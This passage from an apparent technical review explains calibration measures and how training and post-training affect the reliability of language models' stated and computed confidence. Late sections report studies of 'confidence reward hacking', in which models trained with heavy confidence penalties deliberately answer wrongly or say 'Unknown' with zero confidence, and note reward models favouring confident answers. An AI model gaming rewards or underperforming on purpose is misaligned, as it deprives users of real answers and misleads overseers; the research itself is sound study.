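Without bins, the estimated ECE can be large even when the true ECE is zero. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two cases share a prediction, so each forms its own group, with an observed frequency of either 0 or 1. The gap between prediction and observed frequency is therefore at least 1/3 in every case, and it averages about 0.48 however many cases we collect.

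A better formula can't solve this in general. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise version of an earlier impossibility result, for the ECE with squared gaps. If a model's predictions cover some interval around 0.5, then for any estimation method, whatever the sample size, there are possible populations on which its average result is wrong by at least 0.125, or by an amount arbitrarily close to that. Model C's squared ECE, by comparison, is 0.021. Such large errors are possible because the true frequency could swing up and down between predictions so close together that no sample would reveal it.

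Real models probably don't behave this badly. Chatterjee and Barber consider it a mild assumption that the gap between prediction and frequency changes fairly smoothly, and their own measure, rankECE, works well when it does. It sorts the cases by prediction and multiplies each case's error by that of its neighbour:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \bigl(y_{(i)} - p_{(i)}\bigr)\bigl(y_{(i+1)} - p_{(i+1)}\bigr)$$

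Here $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest prediction and $y_{(i)}$ its outcome. If the model is calibrated, the errors average zero at every level of prediction, so the products average zero too. If every prediction is 0.1 too high, the products average about 0.01, which is the squared gap. The measure uses no bins, and its expected value is at most the true squared ECE.

ECE has another fault, which would remain even with unlimited data: a tiny change in a model's predictions can change it greatly. Gopalan and Hu consider a population with two equally common types, which we can take to be patients who are never ill and patients who are always ill. A model that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If its predictions shift by just 0.001, to 0.499 for the first type and 0.501 for the second, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, because everyone at 0.499 is healthy and everyone at 0.501 is ill.

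Binning makes this worse. With two bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two types and the ECE is 0.499, but with three bins, both types fall in the middle bin and the ECE is zero. The ECE keeps alternating between these values for larger even and odd numbers of bins. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and the number of cases, and small differences in ECE between two models may not be meaningful.

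### Measures that don't jump

Smooth calibration error repairs the jump by restricting the tests that an observer may use. Both it and ECE are the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(p(x))\,(y - p(x))\bigr]$$

over a set of functions $w$ that give each prediction a weight between −1 and 1. For ECE, $w$ can be any such function, so we choose 1 where the model's predictions are too low and −1 where they are too high. For smooth calibration error, $w$ may change no faster than the prediction itself. The weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can then differ by at most 0.002, and the error of the slightly altered model falls from 0.499 to about 0.0005. Model C's predictions are far apart, so it changes much less, from 0.125 to about 0.091.

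Distance to calibration is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. For the model that predicts 0.499 and 0.501, it is 0.001, because we can move both predictions to 0.5. This is perhaps the most natural definition of being nearly calibrated, but predictions and outcomes alone don't determine it.

An example adapted from Gopalan and Hu shows why. A model gives 600 patients a 0.4 probability of an illness and another 600 a probability of 0.6, and half of each group is ill. If the patients within each group are otherwise alike, the nearest calibrated model gives everyone 0.5, at a distance of 0.1. But suppose that 100 of the patients at 0.4 have a condition that always causes the illness, and that 100 of those at 0.6 are immune. Of the remaining 500 at 0.4, 200 are ill, or 40%, and of the remaining 500 at 0.6, 300 are ill, or 60%. Those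 predictions are already calibrated, so we only have to move the other 200 patients, half of whom are ill, to 0.5. The average change is then about 0.017, even though the predictions and outcomes are the same as in the first case.

Smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance that the data allow, and we can estimate it efficiently. But its name is easy to confuse with others. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that two other measures are both called "smooth ECE". The better behaved of the two averages the gaps over nearby predictions and automatically sets how wide a range to average over.

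Gopalan and Hu list four properties that a good measure should have:

1. A low error should preserve the benefits of calibration, including its guarantee to people who make decisions.
2. We should be able to estimate it from a reasonable number of predictions and outcomes.
3. Tiny changes in the predictions should not change it much.
4. It should extend beyond two outcomes.

In 2025 they knew of no measure with all four properties. ECE has only the first. They credit smooth calibration error with the first three, but its guarantee to decision makers is weak. An error of 0.01 may still allow a loss on the order of 0.1.

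Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the first two properties conflict if people act on the exact predictions. They solve this by having people round the predictions before acting on them. Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), rounds each prediction randomly up or down to a grid and estimates how much a decision maker could lose by trusting the rounded predictions. It sets the grid spacing so that the rounding error and the estimated loss are about equal.

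SCDL also needs less data than a binned ECE with a comparable guarantee. Even a calibrated model shows some error by chance, and reducing that error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many cases with binned ECE but somewhat more than 100 times as many with SCDL. SCDL has the first three properties, but it works only for predictions with two possible outcomes, so it can't yet measure the calibration of a classifier's whole distribution or a language model's open-ended answers.

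One might also want a measure that gives forecasters no reason to lie. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes how a forecaster can lower her ECE by misreporting what she believes. Suppose she predicts 100 tosses of a fair coin, then 100 events that she knows won't happen, then 100 that she knows will. If she reports honestly throughout, giving each toss 0.5, and 55 tosses come up heads, her ECE is about 0.017. If she instead reports 0.5 for ten of the events that she knows won't happen, she has 55 successes in 110 predictions at 0.5, and her ECE is zero. The Brier score would have penalized each of those ten false reports by 0.25.

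Gokul and colleagues prove that when predictions are made one after another, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can remove this incentive entirely. But a measure can make the incentive very small by ignoring errors that chance could explain and adding a small multiple of the Brier score.

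## How training makes computed probabilities reliable or unreliable

Developers usually train classifiers with the logarithmic score, which is proper and so gives some reason to expect the trained network to be calibrated. A 2005 study found that neural networks typically were calibrated on tasks with two classes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were much more accurate but no longer calibrated.

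### How a network becomes overconfident

The main example in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compares two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network with a 1990s design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A more modern 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy and its ECE was 16.53%.

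Guo and colleagues measured 19 combinations of network and dataset, 15 with images and four with text. Most had an expected calibration error between 4% and 10%. Two were below 1%, a network that read house numbers and one that sorted news articles. Both were wrong in only 2% or 3% of cases, which left little room for overconfidence.

The researchers then varied one feature of a network at a time. ECE rose when they added layers, made the layers wider, used batch normalization (a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range during training), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They offer an explanation of how miscalibration arises, but they don't claim that any of these features causes it.

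Early in training, a network can lower its logarithmic loss by correcting its mistakes. Once it classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident.

Suppose there are two classes and a network gives all its answers the same confidence. It classifies all the training images correctly and 80% of new images. If its confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.99 while its accuracy stays the same, its loss on the training images falls from 0.22 to 0.01, but its loss on new images rises from 0.50 to 0.93 because the loss on each wrong answer is now much larger.

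A network's accuracy can improve while its probabilities get worse. Guo and colleagues found that late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet, its loss on test images rose while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who wanted the lowest error rate would have trained the network through this phase and ended up with worse probabilities.

### Temperature scaling

Overconfidence of this kind is easy to reduce after training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

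$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With a temperature of 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit become 1, 0.5 and 0. The probability of "cat" falls from about 0.67 to 0.51, "dog" rises from 0.24 to 0.31, and "rabbit" rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The answer is still "cat". A temperature below 1 makes the network more confident instead.

We choose $T$ by finding the value that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled cases that the network hasn't trained on. The network's weights stay fixed, and the search takes a fraction of a second. This method reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%. For two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the ECE fell from about 6% to 2%.

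More flexible methods often did worse. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant, which requires fitting more than 10,000 numbers for 100 classes. It overfitted the labelled cases and increased the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier, but the multipliers came out nearly equal. Guo and colleagues conclude that miscalibration in these networks consists, to a good approximation, of exaggerating all the logits by the same factor.

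Temperature scaling can't correct other forms of miscalibration. The earlier model gives half its patients a 0.3 probability of illness and the other half 0.7, when 20% of the first group and 60% of the second are ill. Correcting it requires moving 0.3 away from 0.5 and 0.7 toward it, but any temperature other than 1 moves both numbers toward 0.5 or both away from it. The temperature with the lowest loss here is exactly 1, so temperature scaling would change nothing. Platt scaling, an older method for two outcomes, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. It could correct this model because the added number can lower both probabilities.

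Temperature scaling also can't make a network more accurate, because the highest logit remains the highest. With two classes, it preserves the ranking of cases by probability, so it can't improve discrimination. Nor does it change which features the network uses. A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them will still do so, but with lower confidence.

The method also needs labelled cases, which Guo and colleagues assume come from the same distribution as the cases people will use the network on. For example, a temperature that suits one hospital's patients may not suit another's.

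### Newer image classifiers

The results from 2017 suggested that networks would become less well calibrated as they became larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the 2017 networks.

The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer families were among the best calibrated. Neither is a convolutional network, the older type that applies the same small filters across an image. Both kept their advantage after temperature scaling, so that advantage didn't come only from having average confidence closer to their accuracy.

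Size doesn't seem to explain the difference. Within most of the families Minderer and colleagues studied, the larger networks were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either. For one ResNet, increasing the initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE after temperature scaling at 1.85%. Training for longer made networks more accurate but worse calibrated, much as in 2017. The researchers speculate that architecture matters.

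These findings make it hard to predict a classifier's calibration from its accuracy or size. They also don't explain why some networks are well calibrated without being trained specifically for calibration.

### Why ordinary training can produce calibration

No real network outputs exactly the true probabilities, so a proper scoring rule doesn't by itself explain good calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a much weaker condition is enough for good calibration. The condition is that the model is locally loss-optimal, meaning that no simple adjustment to its probabilities would reduce its expected loss by much.

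Suppose a model gives each answer in a group a 70% probability of being right, but only 60% of them are right. With two possible outcomes, its average loss on the group is 0.696. Giving 60% instead would lower the loss to 0.673. This improvement requires only a rule that replaces 70% with 60%, with no new knowledge about any particular case, so training to lower the loss should already have produced it.

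Błasiok and colleagues prove that if no adjustment that varies gradually with the prediction can lower a model's loss by much, the model has a low smooth calibration error. They also prove the converse. A model can meet this condition without being good at its task, as Model A does perfectly by giving every patient the same 0.3.

The proof doesn't establish that real networks meet the condition. Błasiok and colleagues consider it plausible that well-trained networks do, but the 110-layer ResNet clearly didn't. Dividing all its logits by a single number after training greatly reduced its loss on new cases, which is the loss that matters for the condition.

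Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why some classifiers are overconfident while language models that have completed only their first stage of training tend not to be. Developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate, so they often keep training while the loss on new cases rises.

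### From tokens to meanings

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. Local loss optimality gives a reason to expect its token probabilities to be calibrated. But the training penalty depends only on the probabilities of tokens, so it isn't obvious that calibration should extend to the meaning of a whole answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless argue that a model should be semantically calibrated under certain conditions, meaning that its sampled confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where 70% of the model's replies share the most common meaning, that meaning should be correct 70% of the time.

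The argument begins with a way of adjusting the probability of a meaning. Let $p(z)$ be the probability of a complete reply $z$, and let $c$ be the model's sampled confidence on the question. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply with the most common meaning by $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The function $\tau$ can assign any number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence.

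Suppose a model gives the answer "Paris" a total probability of 0.70, split among three wordings with probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. If $\tau(0.7)$ is −0.44, these fall to about 0.34, 0.17 and 0.09, which add up to 0.60. If only 60% of the answers to which the model gives a probability of 0.70 are right, this adjustment lowers its loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings if and only if no such adjustment would lower its expected loss. This holds for any model, set of questions and way of grouping replies. They also prove an approximate version, in which a nearly calibrated model is one whose expected loss such adjustments could barely lower.

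Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that a base model has already made every improvement that it could easily learn. A related theorem partly supports this. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the network with the lowest loss among slightly larger networks has little to gain from those adjustments. But the theorem concerns the best network of a given size, which actual training may not find.

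It remains to ask which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model produces its reply one token at a time, so it must lower the probability of a meaning by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Let $g(t_{\le i})$ be the probability that a reply beginning with the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_i$ will end up with the most common meaning. The adjusted probability of the next token is then

$$\tilde{p}(t_i \mid t_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g(t_{\le i})\bigr]$$

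In the example, $e^{\tau(c)}$ is about 0.64, so the adjustment multiplies the probability of starting with "Paris" by 0.64 and leaves the probability of "Rome" unchanged before rescaling. For "The", the factor depends on how many replies that start this way go on to name Paris. If 70% do, it is 0.75. To adjust the first token correctly, the model therefore needs information about its likely answer before it has settled on any wording.

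Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can compute these values of $g$, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment. They do not show that training would find this adjustment.

Their main claim is therefore a conjecture. They expect a base model to be semantically calibrated, on questions like those in its training data, if it can easily learn to predict from the question alone how its replies will be distributed among meanings. It needs to foresee only its own answers and doesn't need to know which one is correct. From the conjecture they draw three predictions:

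1. Base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, in a phrase or a sentence.
2. Post-training can break this calibration if it uses something other than a proper scoring rule.
3. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, can break it too, because on a hard problem the model cannot foresee its answer until it has done the work.

The last two predictions say only that the reason to expect calibration disappears. A model could still be calibrated by some other route.

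### Testing the three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models and their post-trained versions from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and a family from Google, with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths problems), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). The researchers included five worked examples in each prompt and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or a chain of reasoning. For every question, they sampled 50 replies and grouped them by meaning. They ran more than 650 evaluations.

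Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with under a billion weights were well calibrated, although they were often wrong. Across models, calibration had no visible relation to accuracy. Calibration also differed little between phrases and sentences, as one would expect if the models' probabilities for a meaning don't depend on its wording.

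Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights: the base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned model after direct preference optimization (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, using the same logarithmic penalty as the original training. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. The base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly overconfident. This fits the prediction well, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

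Chain-of-thought reasoning broke calibration on the maths problems and made base models underconfident. This can happen if, for example, 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes. The sampled confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is correct. If this happens on nearly every question, the most common answer is right almost 100% of the time. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on the competition problems.

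The researchers also tested the conjecture more directly. They attached a small set of extra weights to Qwen base models of five sizes and trained them to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from a GSM8K question alone. In the chain-of-thought condition, the extra weights had to produce the final answer without any of the reasoning. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the predictions were accurate and poorly calibrated where they were not. This result is a correlation on one dataset and one model family, so it supports the proposed mechanism but does not establish it.

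Calibration also depends on the questions resembling the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues say that TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, doesn't meet this condition, so models may well be miscalibrated there.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, often followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

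Training for reward can make a model overconfident. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and a correct answer earns one point. If the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it earns $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ points on average. If it always answers A, it earns 0.70. Training for reward therefore pushes the model's probability of A toward 1, while training on the logarithmic score would have kept it at 0.7.

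In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion weights on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with size, and the largest models were well calibrated. But calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the models seemed biased against choosing.

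In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested versions of their language models trained with RLHF. These appeared very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three different sets of questions. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 99% into about 86%. The researchers took this as a sign that good calibration can survive some kinds of fine-tuning, but warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage it in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

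Later reports also link RLHF to worse calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model trained to predict tokens and then fine-tuned with RLHF. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

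Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six newer open models. To find out whether post-training itself or the chat format does the harm, they tested each post-trained model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without the chat template. Chat software wraps a question in this template to mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only with the template.

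| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

*ECE of token probabilities on MMLU; B stands for billion weights*

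On average, post-training added 13 percentage points to the expected calibration error (ECE), and the template added about three more. Accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same two steps. In each family, the smaller model ended up less well calibrated than the larger one.

The table's ECE values seem to cover only each model's top answer, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they cover the probabilities of all four options. Measured over all four, a model with 58% accuracy that was always certain of one option would have an ECE of about 0.21, but the small Gemma model, which has that accuracy, has an ECE of 0.421. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between columns, but it matters when comparing the table with results from elsewhere.

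Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for a commercial model such as GPT-5.2, whose base version isn't public. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and measured P(True), the probability that the model assigns to the answer being true. For GPT-5.2, P(True) was about eight percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and ECE rose by a similar amount. In the six open models, the average difference in P(True) was 16 points. The chat format can therefore raise a model's confidence in an answer without any new evidence that the answer is right.

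Researchers have proposed several reasons why preference training in particular should cause overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others, who found that the models that score answers during RLHF often favour confident answers, correct or not. They also cite Xiao and others, who argue that preference training concentrates probability on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that may be right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points to how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high scores rewards guessing.

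Post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that answer questions about images before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it declined on. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. At a similar level, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right. This comparison doesn't show how post-training affected either model, but it does show that similar confidence can be much more reliable in one model than in another.

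Temperature scaling remains the simplest remedy, but its limits matter more for language models. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, observe that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, so a single temperature fits poorly. Their method predicts a separate temperature for each token, and they report improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Fitting a temperature also normally requires labelled answers, which can be scarce. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) proposes calibrating a post-trained model on unlabelled questions, using its better-calibrated base model as a guide.

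### Confidence before and after reasoning

Many recent models are further trained to reason at length before they answer. This training may not matter much on short factual questions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned ones, which it attributes to how little reasoning such questions require.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found a different result for maths problems in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained three versions of one instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using the same collection of problems for each. The first version imitated correct solutions by a stronger model. The second used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model wrote solutions and the stronger model guided each token.

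The researchers scored confidence by how strongly the softmax favoured a few tokens over the others. This score isn't a probability of being right, so they tested only whether it ranked solved problems above failed ones. They took the score before each model began reasoning, then paired problems it went on to solve with problems it failed. The solved problem had the higher score in 59% of pairs for the original model and 64% for the distilled one. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the figure was 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its initial confidence tended to be higher on problems it would get wrong.

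The order changed after the reasoning was complete. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, then compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident 10%. Restricting the vote to the most confident 10% raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but lowered it by about five percentage points for the other two models.

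For the model trained by reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only after the model had committed to an approach. This fits the idea that a model cannot predict its answer to a hard problem before working on it, although the study didn't measure calibration directly. The distilled model's confidence, by contrast, was useful early on, but toward the end of the reasoning it could be higher in wrong solutions than in right ones.

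## Whether a language model's stated confidence reflects what it computes

Most people who use a language model never see its token probabilities or a set of sampled replies. They can ask the model how sure it is, but its reply is only more text. The model might write "95%" because its activations contain evidence that the answer is right, or because confident replies earned high scores during post-training, and users can't tell which from the number alone.

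### Calibrated or faithful

A stated confidence is faithful if the model produces it from its own internal evidence about whether its answer is right. It only has to match how often the answers are right to be calibrated, so it can have either property without the other.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give an example of calibration without faithfulness. They asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small post-trained model, factual questions from PopQA, then asked for its confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 99. The ECE was 0.568. They fitted Platt scaling to half of the answers and applied it to the other half, where the ECE fell to 0.008. The correction came from a record of which answers had been right, and it changed nothing inside the model. If the model had written "90" after every answer, whatever its activations contained, Platt scaling would have replaced each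 90 with the overall share of right answers, and the result would still have been well calibrated.

A model's stated confidence would be faithful but not calibrated if it reflected good internal evidence but was always 20 percentage points too high. Gemma 3 27B may be a less clear-cut real example. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, its stated confidence on trivia questions had an ECE of 0.12. That confidence fell when the researchers copied in activations from a question on which the model had low confidence, so it depends on something the model computed, though it is harder to show that what it depends on is evidence of being right.

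### Numbers near the top of the scale

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three recent open models to a large set of maths problems, with ten answers per problem and a stated confidence for each answer. For each model, fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers usually had high stated confidence too.

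A model's stated confidences can be informative even when they cluster in a narrow range, for example if it tends to write 99 after right answers and 90 after wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and found that, in pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 71% of the time. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens did slightly better, at 75%. For ranking this model's answers, then, someone with access to token probabilities would have had little reason to ask it how sure it was.

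Studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Just Ask for Calibration* found stated confidence better calibrated in post-trained models. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found the same for three models on competition maths, with an expected calibration error of 15% to 36% for stated confidence and 68% to 75% for the token probability of the answer. One likely reason is that a final answer follows almost automatically from a written-out solution, so its token probability can be close to 1 even when the solution contains a mistake.

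On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, however, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True), which also comes from the softmax, was better calibrated than a stated percentage in all six post-trained models. For Qwen3 30B, the ECE was 0.19 with P(True) and 0.68 with stated percentages. Their test penalized models that habitually write high numbers, because each model had to rate all four options in turn and three were wrong.

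Like P(True), stated confidence is higher when an answer appears in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appears in the user's. The difference was 18 points on average when the six models gave percentages, and 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high", which the researchers converted to numbers. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence, but a faithful confidence shouldn't depend on who gives the answer.

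### Paying a model to state its real chance of being right

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for right answers and ignores what it says about its confidence. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. Let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

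$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model's average reward is highest when it states $c = p$. That reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so answering as well as it can also increases the reward.

Both terms of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that states its true probability $p$ of being right would receive $-p(1-p)$ on average. This is zero, the highest possible reward, whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so a model can earn it by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B with only this penalty, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

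Even with a reward for correctness, too heavy a penalty can lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If we double the Brier penalty, the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly becomes $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The model then does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns a reward of 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They found it on reading questions from which they had randomly removed two of the source texts, making some questions much harder than others.

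| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on the modified reading questions after training with each reward*

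The doubled penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up where its chances were poor. With the logarithmic penalty, a model scores better by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%, and accuracy fell further. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But we can't predict from the mathematics when a model will learn to do this. The doubled penalty hardly affected accuracy on one set of maths problems and reduced it to almost zero on another.

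Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that encourage a model to try to answer correctly and to state its confidence honestly, but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One of them gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 scores about −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. In theory, a model maximises its expected reward under any of them by stating its true probability of being right, but training stops short of that maximum, and the models tended to err in the direction that was penalised less. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. The reward that penalised overconfidence most severely lowered accuracy on the easiest questions in one set of maths problems from 53% to 33%.

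A reward can also improve calibration without making the confidence more informative. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR on maths problems, its expected calibration error fell, but its confidence did not become better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. After training, the model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

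They trace this to the clustering at the top of the scale. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model tries. If a model writes the confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient that raises or lowers the logit of $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing $c_i$ and $J$ is the average expected reward over all the values the model might write. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.60 with probability 0.01. The better value, 0.60, receives a push of about 0.0012. If the model had written both values equally often, the push would have been about 25 times as strong.

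Their remedy, CalibSFT, broadens the range of confidences before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one a target of 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers at each target. It learns to write a low confidence after a wrong answer but doesn't learn to imitate the reasoning that led to it. Starting from this stage improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

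Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a single confidence number has been used for two different estimates. Before a model reasons, its confidence can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem. Afterwards, it can estimate whether this solution is right. On a problem that the model solves in 60% of attempts, the best initial estimate is 60%, but the best final estimate might be 95% after a clean solution and 10% after a muddled one. CALIBER asks the model for both numbers, and rewards the first for matching the share of attempts that succeed and the second for matching the outcome of the attempt. For a model with 7 billion weights, this halved the ECE on maths problems compared with the best single-number method, and gave the best discrimination.

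RLCR's reward can improve discrimination too. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is RLCR's formula written out for the two cases. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. If the trained model had given its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have been about 0.230, so its confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The difference from the result for Qwen3 may be due to the model or to the type of question.

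### From the answer to the number

None of this shows how a model arrives at the confidence it states. It might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might form an assessment while answering and report it later. Kumaran and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish between these two possibilities.

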